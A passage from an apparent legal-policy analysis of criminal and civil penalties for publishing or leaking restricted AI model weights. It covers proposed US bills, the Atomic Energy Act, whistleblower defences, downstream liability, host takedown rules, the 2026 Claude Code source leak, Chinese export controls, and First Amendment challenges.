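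The employee in Case B might avoid charges. He works for the company, so he is not unaffiliated, but he is not one of its decision-makers either. If the final text matched the description in Tom's Guide, a prosecutor would have to stretch one of those two categories to include him. The thief in Case C easily fits the unaffiliated category. The managers in Case A could also face prison if their model had a listed trait or they had trained it in breach of the pause.

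*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September 2026) compares the AI bill's 20-year penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because unlawfully taking part in developing an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years and possibly life under 42 U.S.C. 2272. A closer match is another statute, which sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But both nuclear offences require a person to act knowingly or wilfully, so the AI bill would impose a comparable sentence for a less guilty state of mind.

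### The Decoupling Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. It would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting American AI technology there. Violators would face the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

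Hawley's bill would not directly forbid a company to publish weights in the United States, so a prosecutor would have to argue that posting them on a page anyone in China can open is an export to China. The company in Case A might respond that it had blocked Chinese internet addresses, though someone elsewhere could still download the file and send it to China. The bill also has no capability threshold, so the same 20-year maximum could apply to releasing a small translation model and a dangerous frontier model. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

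### The penalties for nuclear secrets

The law on nuclear information is a better guide to sentencing than either bill. The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", which includes information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. The category can include information that a private person worked out without government help.

The Act sets different penalties for different states of mind. A person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. A person who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have either effect faces up to 10 years. Government employees, contractors and licence holders who knowingly give the data to someone unauthorised, but without such intent or reason to believe, face only a fine of up to $12,500 under a separate section.

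An AI law could copy this arrangement. Someone who publishes weights to help terrorists deserves a much longer sentence than someone who publishes them to impress his friends, although the public receives the same file. But the lowest penalty, $12,500, would be too weak for model weights, because an employee could decide that leaking them was worth paying that amount.

The Atomic Energy Act might already apply to a model that could reproduce protected weapons designs, but it would not cover one that posed only cyberattack or biological risks. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was somewhat unlikely to use the Act for AI licensing without new legislation.

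### Whether prison is worth its costs

Prison can deter people whom fines cannot. The employee in Case B had a buyer offering $100,000, and even the largest fine he could pay meant an expected loss of only $80,000. If he would pay $100,000 to avoid each year in prison, a five-year sentence adds another $100,000 at the same 20% chance of being caught. His expected loss is then $180,000, which exceeds the buyer's offer. Prison can also deter an executive whose company would find a way to compensate him for a fine, since nobody can serve his sentence for him.

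*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much better evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime than that a longer sentence does. Doubling the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would probably deter fewer leaks than keeping good records of who copied the weights. Neither measure will do much to deter a thief in a country that refuses to extradite him, or an employee who wants to become a martyr.

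Vagueness is the main objection to the current proposals. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the superintelligence bill would outlaw models that frontier companies already develop. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the first trait the bill forbids. A court could read the bill more narrowly, since a press release does not define a crime, but researchers should not have to risk prison to learn what the bill covers.

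A public register removes most of this uncertainty because the accused can look up the model. But a derivative may contain restricted weights under another name, and a university researcher might publish it without realising. She would not be guilty if the offence required knowledge, but if recklessness were enough, she would have to worry about every file with an unclear history. Some researchers would then stop publishing harmless models, without the public knowing which ones.

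Imprisoning people for mistakes would also make companies less safe. A security engineer who finds a weakness may hesitate to write it down if the note could become evidence against her. American aviation has a partial solution. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who inadvertently break a rule and report it to a NASA-run system within 10 days, but not for deliberate or criminal acts. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to use a prompt report against the person who made it, unless that person leaked the weights on purpose or lied in the report.

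### A defence for whistleblowers

An employee who copies documents to prove that his company faked a safety test or hid a theft may expose himself to a trade-secret charge, and a broad release law could add another. Existing protections help only partly. California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not protect those employees from federal prosecution.

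Under 18 U.S.C. 1833, federal trade-secret law exempts from its criminal penalties anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A release law should include the same immunity and extend it to the software listed on the register. The immunity should also cover reports to Congress and to an inspector general, because the regulator may share responsibility for the violation.

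Canada's secrecy law has a defence for some officials who disclose secrets in the public interest. They must normally have tried the authorised channels first and received no response within a reasonable time, unless they had to speak out to prevent death or serious injury. A court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy.

A whistleblower defence would work for documents about an AI company, including test results, internal warnings and descriptions of what a model can do. An employee who had reported a faked test to the regulator and heard nothing for 30 days could take the evidence to a newspaper. He would need to reasonably believe that it showed a serious danger or violation, but he would not have to be right. Once he had produced some evidence to support the defence, the prosecution should have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

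The whistleblower defence should not cover publishing restricted weights. The public doesn't need to run a company's model to judge whether the company lied, and no court can undo the release if the whistleblower was mistaken. If the weights themselves are the evidence, the whistleblower can give the regulator the file's location and fingerprint and ask for an urgent inspection. If he fears that managers will delete the file first, a judge could order the company to deposit a sealed copy with an independent custodian the same day.

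Employees can also campaign in public without revealing secrets. The Los Angeles Times reported that when the superintelligence bill appeared, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it under their own names. A release offence would not cover them. It also should not cover the employee in Case B if he had given a journalist the company's internal safety reports after the regulator ignored him, but left the weights where they were.

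## Liability for copying, hosting or reusing released code

In Case B, one employee posts the weights. Thousands of strangers may then download them, and some will repost, alter or sell them. A downstream user is anyone who downloads, hosts, alters or builds on code someone else released. Most downstream users never worked for the developer or held a licence, and many may not know the model is restricted. Federal trade-secret law can punish someone who knowingly possesses a stolen secret, but it requires an economic motive, which a person who downloads the file out of curiosity usually lacks.

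### Who should be liable, and for what

The penalty should depend on what the person knew and how much they added to the danger. The table shows one way to divide downstream users.

| Person | What would justify a penalty | What the person must know | Suitable sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious downloader | Keeping the file after a deadline for deleting it | That the model is restricted | Small civil penalty |
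| Researcher | Keeping the file without telling the regulator, or storing it carelessly | That the model is restricted | Civil penalty; loss of access to research programmes |
| Reposter | Making the file public again | That the model is restricted | Criminal charge |
| Developer who alters or sells the model | Selling it, or publishing a version without safeguards | That it comes from a restricted model; for a fine, ignoring clear signs is enough | Order to stop and a fine of twice the gain; criminal charge if he knew |
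| Host | Leaving the file up after a notice | That the notice identified this file | Daily fine |

Downloading alone should not be an offence. In Case A the weights appear on the company's own page, probably with a copyright licence attached, so a visitor could reasonably think the release is lawful. But BitTorrent users automatically pass the file on, so a prosecutor could call each of them a distributor. The law should ignore this automatic sharing until the user receives a notice, and treat it as publication if the user then leaves the program running.

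Researchers need different treatment because attackers will also have the model, and someone has to find out what it can do. The law could let a researcher keep a copy if she told the regulator within two weeks, stored it securely and shared it with nobody. The duty to report would need a promise of immunity, because reporting could incriminate the researcher. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun when registering it would have incriminated him.

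A person who knowingly reposts the file commits the same act as the original leaker, but the harm depends heavily on timing. Someone who posts a new copy an hour after the official page comes down may do nearly as much damage as the leaker, while the ten-thousandth copy does almost no further harm. Courts should therefore consider how easily the public could already get the file. Newspapers and others who lawfully receive leaked material can also raise a free-speech defence.

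Developers who sell products built on the model are the easiest to punish, because they have customers, bank accounts and business addresses, and a fine can take away what they earned. It is reasonable to expect them to check the register of restricted models before selling anything. Their customers should not be liable, because a hospital that buys a medical chatbot cannot inspect its weights.

### Proving what people knew

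A public register lets people find out that a model is restricted, but it doesn't prove that a particular person checked. Prosecutors would need more direct evidence. A hosting site could message every account that had downloaded the file and record who opened the message. The regulator cannot notify BitTorrent users this way, because an internet address identifies a connection, which a whole household may share. Uploading the file again under a false name after a site has removed it is also fairly clear evidence that the person knew about the restriction.

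The Constitution forbids Congress to make an act criminal retroactively, so the law could not punish people for lawfully downloading the model before the notice. It could forbid them to keep the file, provided they had time to delete it.

Altered copies are harder to recognise. Changing a single weight completely changes a file's digital fingerprint, so a site that only matched fingerprints would miss the altered file. An expert comparing the weights should still recognise a model after light fine-tuning or compression, which leave most of the pattern intact. The expert would be less certain if somebody had blended several models, and would find no match in a distilled copy. A company that runs a stolen model on its own servers never shows anyone the weights, so the regulator would need the power to inspect them.

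Honest developers can also get this wrong. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Nearly all had a model card, a page where the developer describes the model, but the cards rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced it through distillation or synthetic data. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" and propose a standard card that lists a model's ancestors.

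A release law could require such a list from anyone who sells a model above a certain size. A leaker would lie on the list, but the lie would help prove that he knew. An honest developer further down the chain could rely on the list, and that reliance should protect him from a fine until he receives a notice.

### Too many people to punish

If 50,000 people kept a copy of the model in Case B and each civil case cost the government $10,000, suing them all would cost $500 million, as much as the company spent on training the model. Suing only a few would be cheap but arbitrary. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry sued roughly 35,000 people for sharing music. One of them, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The campaign did not stop file-sharing, and suing a few students to deter others would probably not stop people from copying the model.

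Small penalties are also weak deterrents here. If a person who keeps the file has a 1% chance of being caught, a $1,000 fine costs him $10 on average. A large fine would be out of proportion to what he did.

An amnesty would be a cheaper way to get copies deleted. The regulator could give people 30 days from the first public notice to delete the file anonymously. Anyone who did so would face no penalty for having downloaded or kept it. Companies and universities, which have the machines most able to run a large model, would probably comply because their lawyers would insist. The amnesty should not cover people who sold the model or knowingly reposted it, since they could otherwise distribute it for a month and delete their own copy on the last day.

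Nobody can verify that a private person has deleted a file, so the amnesty would mainly separate people with no particular use for the model from those determined to keep it. The regulator could then concentrate on people who repost the model, sell it or remove its safeguards.

### The exposure of Claude Code

An accident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much faster downstream users can act than the code's owner. At the end of March, the company published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file that should have stayed private. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code in nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found it and posted a link. Anthropic called the incident "human error, not a security breach", though Fortune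 (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that the archive held the software that manages a user's interaction with Anthropic's models, including the instructions the models receive and the loop in which they use tools and correct their own work. Competitors could learn from it, but the archive contained no model weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude on their own machine.

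Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing copies. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, the folders in which users keep projects. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which are copies that other users had made of it. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns*, the company explained that the repository it named belonged to a network of forks connected to Anthropic's own public repository. Anthropic therefore did not mean to target about 99% of the repositories that GitHub disabled.

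The press often described this as 8,100 separate requests, as heise online's *Claude Code Leak* did. Anthropic's statement refers to a single notice, which is more plausible because one notice can cover a whole network of forks. According to Jenkins, GitHub received 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Since 2014, GitHub's stated rule has been to take down forks only if the notice explicitly includes them (*A Better DMCA Process*, 2014). One badly drafted line in a notice can therefore remove thousands of projects that don't infringe.

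The takedowns removed the direct copies that were easiest to find, but they came late. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. That number is hard to reconcile with the 97 repositories in the final request, so the number of copies is uncertain.

A rewritten version then made the takedowns much less useful. Overnight, Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, and he published the result as Claw-Code. It collected about 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month later. According to Jenkins, it became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history.

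No court has tested whether Claw-Code was lawful. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* describes "clean room" development, which has long let programmers avoid copyright claims. One team studies the original program and writes down what it does, and a separate team writes new code from that description. It is unclear whether an AI tool that rewrites the code in one night keeps these two steps separate. Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and American courts do not recognise copyright in work a machine created by itself.

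Model weights would be harder to disguise than source code. A programmer can read source code and rewrite it, but nobody can do that with billions of numbers. Fine-tuned weights can still be traced, and distillation takes time and computing power. Unpublished training software, which a register might also list, is a greater problem. A law could punish whoever leaked it, but a rewritten version could spread widely within a day, and its users would have copied only the ideas. The register should therefore list as little software as possible.

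### A safe harbour for hosts

Hosting sites cannot inspect every file before users post it, and a law that punished them for every restricted file would push them to delete anything doubtful. The DMCA's safe harbour avoids this by protecting a site from damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. A modified version would work for restricted models.

The main change is faster removal. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a user often gets a chance to change a project before GitHub disables it. If the user makes changes and the copyright owner doesn't respond within two weeks, GitHub treats the complaint as withdrawn. This process suits a dispute over a few lines of code, but a restricted model could spread worldwide during the wait.

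A host could instead keep its protection by doing four things:

- blocking the file within six hours of a notice from the regulator;
- keeping the download records;
- warning the accounts that had downloaded the file;
- checking new uploads against the file's fingerprint.

A host should not have to search for altered copies itself, because a small site has no experts who can compare weights. A host that received no notice should be liable only if someone responsible for the site actually knew what the file was. Cloud companies could have the same protection if they closed the accounts of customers who kept running the model after a notice.

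The statute would also have to address Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields American websites from most civil liability for what users post. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, but a host could invoke it against a civil fine unless Congress expressly provided otherwise.

Critics of the DMCA object that sites remove material without a judge's involvement and on hardly any evidence. Anthropic's mistake is a good example. As GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns, a sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages, but a sender who makes an honest mistake owes none. Some developers have suggested that senders should pay a refundable deposit.

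For restricted models, the regulator should normally send the notice, identifying each file by its fingerprint rather than by the network it belongs to. The judge's three-day review of takedown orders would also apply. The deposit is a good idea if a developer needs to send an urgent notice before the regulator has acted.

### Why private law is a weak substitute

Developers already try to control downstream users through copyright and terms of use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that a government could rely on developers' lawsuits instead of creating new penalties.

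Copyright protects human expression, whereas weights are numbers that a training program produces to make a model function. Henderson and Lemley think weights are largely not copyrightable, so a copyright licence for them may cover nothing. No court has settled the point. If Henderson and Lemley are right, takedown notices for leaked weights, including those Meta sent after the LLaMA leak, also have a doubtful basis. Chae and colleagues agree, but they cite Henderson and Lemley for this view, so their agreement is not independent support.

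Contract law does not fill the gap, because terms of use bind at most the people who deal with the company. A stranger who downloads the weights in Case B from a torrent never agreed to them. Even when someone did agree, some American courts refuse to enforce a term that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

In practice, no developer had sought money or a court order for a breach of its terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote. The most any had done was suspend accounts. They point to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, whose terms forbid making sexual images of people without consent. Many users did so anyway, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued the operators of some websites that misused open models.

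Many open models have no use restrictions. Chae and colleagues found in January 2026 that only 21.2% of the top 500 models referred to a use policy, while 61.4% had permissive copyright licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use. Alibaba has announced a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it, and the copyright licence grants broad rights that conflict with it. A court might well hold that a user who saw only the licence did not have fair notice of the policy.

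Chae and colleagues recommend better model cards, standard use policies and new copyright licences that include them. These measures would help developers who publish lawfully to influence what honest users do, but they would not help with a leak, because a thief can post the weights without a model card.

Trade-secret law is probably the best private remedy, because an owner can sue a stranger who knows or has reason to know that the secret was stolen. But code can lose its trade-secret protection once it spreads widely. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop a man from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, partly because many others had already posted it. A developer would therefore have to go to court within days. No private claim helps in Case A, because the only company that could sue is the one that published the model.

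Henderson and Lemley would prefer a legislature to define and restrict harmful uses of AI, because private terms also discourage honest research and limit competition. California's AI Transparency Act instead relies on private terms by making developers contractually require their customers to keep a feature that marks AI-generated content. Developers must withdraw a customer's permission within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the feature. This can work between companies that have signed an agreement, but a rule about restricted weights has to bind people who have signed nothing.

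### Kimi K3 and the limits of jurisdiction

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 from China, where no law appears to have forbidden it. Under the rule suggested earlier for foreign releases, the release would count as lawful publication, so Americans who download the model would commit no offence.

To punish Moonshot, Congress would have to state clearly that the statute applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that it applies only inside the United States. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so a charge would mainly stop Moonshot's executives from travelling to places that might arrest them. A fine could take any money the company held in the United States. Sanctions could cut it off from American customers and suppliers, but none of these penalties would remove the file from a Chinese server.

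American law has more influence over hosts in the United States. Hugging Face is an American company, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, offers its products through Amazon's cloud service. Congress could order Hugging Face and Amazon to remove a particular foreign model. American businesses would then find it much harder to use, because few have the machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A determined user could still download it from a Chinese site and rent chips abroad, and foreign criminals and intelligence services would keep their access.

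### The import ban in the Decoupling Act

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would go further by making the American downloader liable. Section 3(a) would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. Because the ban depends on where the technology was made, downloading Kimi K3 from a French server would probably also violate it.

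The bill defines exporting but not importing, so if a customer in Ohio downloads a copy of Kimi K3 that Hugging Face already has on an American server, it is unclear whether the customer has imported anything or only Hugging Face has. The section does not forbid keeping or copying a model that was in the country before the ban began. It also does not specify whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American fine-tunes it, which matters a great deal for Qwen because it has more than 150,000 derivatives.

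The penalties poorly fit the people they would affect. Unlike the criminal clause, the civil penalty clause mentions no mental state. Under the export-control law the bill borrows from, the civil penalty for a free download could reach $300,000 before adjustment for inflation. A student who downloaded a small Qwen translation model without knowing it was Chinese could in theory owe that amount. The ban has no exception for research, even though American testers need to download a Chinese model to learn how dangerous it is.

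Gupta and Reddie warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill would hurt American AI more than it helped. That seems likely for the import ban, which would deprive American start-ups of cheap models while leaving everybody else free to use them. Combining the ban with a release offence would also have an odd result. A Chinese model that Americans could not legally import would still be available to attackers everywhere, so its availability would still be a good reason to lift the restriction on an equal American model.

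A narrower rule could cover particular foreign models that had failed a published test. It would apply only to hosts and companies that sell services, and it would exempt research. The rule would reduce casual misuse inside the United States without penalizing students.

### China's proposed controls

The Chinese government has much more power over Moonshot than Congress does, and may soon use some of it. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal on 3 December. One part has applied since the day of the announcement, requiring exporters to register exports of the listed technologies.

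ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a model that crosses any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

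The Straits Times describes the test more narrowly, as covering models trained on "important data", so its scope depends on the final wording. Kimi K3 is one of four Chinese models over the second threshold. None was thought to have reached the first by 20 October. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model, though it might still rank in the top ten.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so it would not restrict the published weights of Kimi K3. Its effect on the next model is uncertain. If the first upload of new weights counts as an export, Moonshot would need a licence before publishing them. If the upload itself makes the technology public, Moonshot could escape the rule by publishing, the same gap that American entry 4E091 had. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract,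 which may refer to open releases. The law firm Akin wrote on 20 November, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that it remained unsettled which activities a company must register.

The Chinese government has also signalled that it doesn't want to end open releases. According to The Straits Times, it promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement, so the interim registration rule did not prevent that release. The timing fits ChinaTalk's reasoning, though Moonshot may have planned the date long before.

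Strict Chinese licensing would make an American release offence more useful. Suppose the lag of open models grew from four months to eight because Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. Banning an American release planned for three months after launch would then delay public access to a comparable model by five months instead of one. The lag might not grow that much, because Amazon's Ergo was already close behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. American law could restrict Ergo's successors only if they crossed the threshold. Congress would also be relying on a Chinese policy that it could not enforce and that Beijing could reverse if it came to prefer open models.

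## Whether the penalties would survive free-speech challenges

An American company, leaker or reposter accused of unlawful release would probably argue that the First Amendment protects publishing a model as speech. A court would first decide whether the published file counts as speech. If it does, the court would ask whether the permit rule is a prior restraint (an order or permit requirement that stops speech before publication) and how strictly to review the rule. No court appears to have ruled on model weights, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question even for ordinary software.

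### Source code

About 25 years ago, three federal appeals courts considered whether free-speech protections cover computer code. A fourth reviewed their decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. The Ninth Circuit held that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. A dissenting judge regarded the code as a tool for encrypting messages. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

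In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted the source code and object code (the version a computer runs) of a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit treated both as speech when a programmer uses them to communicate with another programmer, but not when a programmer merely uses them to give a computer a command. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. It also upheld an order forbidding Corley to link to other sites that offered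 the program.

A court could therefore accept that source code is speech and still punish someone for publishing it. Unpublished training software is the part of a register of restricted models most likely to count as speech, which is another reason to list as little of that software as possible.

### Weights

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write, discuss and teach algorithms, usually in a programming language that other engineers can read. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one, and the weights are instructions for a machine, not a person. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans combine artistic choices with functional features, such as lift shafts and fire exits, that do not become speech just because an architect drew them.

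In *Bernstein*, as Krause points out, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of expressive uses. Anyone who compares weights to object code is therefore wrong to cite the case as a refusal to protect such code. *Corley* also weakens the comparison, since it protected object code exchanged between programmers.

Developers' best reply rests on how people use the weights, whether or not anyone reads them. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine them and test claims about them. People also use models to produce speech, and Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text a person creates with one. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although blank paper expresses nothing.

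The government could answer that restricting a few models leaves people plenty of ways to speak, since they could still write about a restricted model, use it through its developer's service or run thousands of other models at home. The government would also be restricting the model for what it can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Mark and Scher are probably right about weights that a company gives away as a product, but less clearly right about weights shared for research. They sensibly advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models strongly.

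### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. According to press reports, people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times. The company sued, but lower courts refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, as recorded in CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*, and the government settled in 2018.

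According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. For a few months, the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives. Since 2020 it has published them online again, but its website screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

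On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. Judge Krause wrote that code is not automatically speech and that whoever claims protection must show that a particular use of it expresses ideas. A court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- its purpose;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

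She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a written score cannot perform a task by itself. She added that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

Both sides of the gun debate have overstated the Third Circuit's ruling. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) claims too much, as does Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026), an article on a gun-rights site which says the court found pure code unprotected. The court decided only that the challengers had not explained what their files did or conveyed, after they had turned down a chance to add those facts. It did not rule on prior restraint or the level of scrutiny. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing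 in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), a statement by one of the challengers, is more accurate in complaining that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggested that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances, because it confirmed that the First Amendment covers some code.

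The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and the challengers petitioned the Supreme Court in August, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In the petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code even if it shows no further signs of expressiveness. Edwards reports that the justices told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. The petition is not among the denials in the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of 16 November, so it may still be pending. A ruling for the challengers would help developers where source code is concerned, but a court would still have to decide whether weights communicate anything.

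Under the Third Circuit's test, the company in Case A would have to explain what its weights communicate and to whom. It would have a better claim if it had published them with a research paper than if it had offered them as a free product. The employee in Case B, who uploads the weights without explanation, would have almost no claim. A person who reposts them might say he is protesting the law, but a court could accept that and still punish him for spreading a dangerous tool, as in *Corley*.

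Since 2020, federal export regulations have required a licence before anyone posts certain ready-to-print gun files online, even though most published software is exempt. A release law could similarly restrict published model weights, which entry 4E091 exempts.

### Is a permit a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication, usually by court order, and courts presume it unconstitutional. An administrative one requires permission first but allows the speech if the applicant meets the conditions. They place a permit rule for open release in the administrative category, which is easier to defend.

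The permit argument is a fallback in case a court rejects their view that weights are not protected. If they are right, a permit rule for weights alone would restrain no protected speech. But a release usually also includes software and documentation, so a permit rule for the whole package could restrain protected speech even if the weights are unprotected.

Developers have a strong objection to classing the licence requirement as an administrative restraint. A film-maker who is refused a licence may be able to cut a scene, but a developer whose model is too capable may have no useful change to make. If the regulator keeps refusing until open rivals catch up, the refusal works like a temporary ban, and a judge might then apply the much stricter test for classic restraints.

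The government's best reply is that a safety permit may not be a restraint on speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court focused on licensing laws closely connected to expression. It cited building permits as an example of a requirement that rarely works as censorship, even though newspapers need buildings too. Testing whether a model can break into computers is more like a building inspection than a review of a newspaper's content. The comparison would fail, however, if officials could refuse a permit because they disliked the model's political answers.

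### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop publication, relying on the Atomic Energy Act's protection of nuclear secrets.

The judge had to apply a demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, *New York Times v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, a court can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge blocked the article because he thought wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper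 published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so the decision is weak precedent.

If a regulator learned that the company in Case A was about to publish, it could ask a judge for a similar order, but it would need solid evidence of what the model could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the cyber risk less speculative, but one break-in is far less than irreparable damage to a nation. A test showing that a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be much stronger evidence.

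A court order against publication would rarely stop a leaker, because the government would have to find him before he finished uploading. *United States v. Progressive* is also weak precedent for orders against people who repost, since the case ended once the information was published elsewhere. The government would have to prove that slowing the spread still mattered. It could do so in the first hours after a very large model leaked, but probably not a month later.

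Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than Morland's article, which he wrote partly to criticise nuclear secrecy. Such criticism is clearly protected political speech, so this difference helps the government. Uncertainty about harm helps the defendant. The judge in Morland's case was dealing with the hydrogen bomb, whose effects were well known, but experts still disagree about how much harm a given model could do.

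### Punishing publication afterwards

Punishment after publication is usually easier to defend than a ban beforehand. A prosecutor has to prove a particular offence to a jury, and the public can see what the accused published. A ban may keep a harmless publication secret because an official predicted it would cause harm. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White voted against stopping the newspapers but suggested that the government might still prosecute them.

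Another difference is that a company that disobeyed a judge's order against publishing would usually lose its chance to challenge the order, while a company that ignored an invalid permit law could challenge the law when prosecuted. This follows from two Supreme Court cases about a 1963 civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Court upheld the punishment of ministers who had disobeyed a court order against marching, without letting them argue that the order was unconstitutional. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), it overturned a conviction for marching without a permit because the permit law gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

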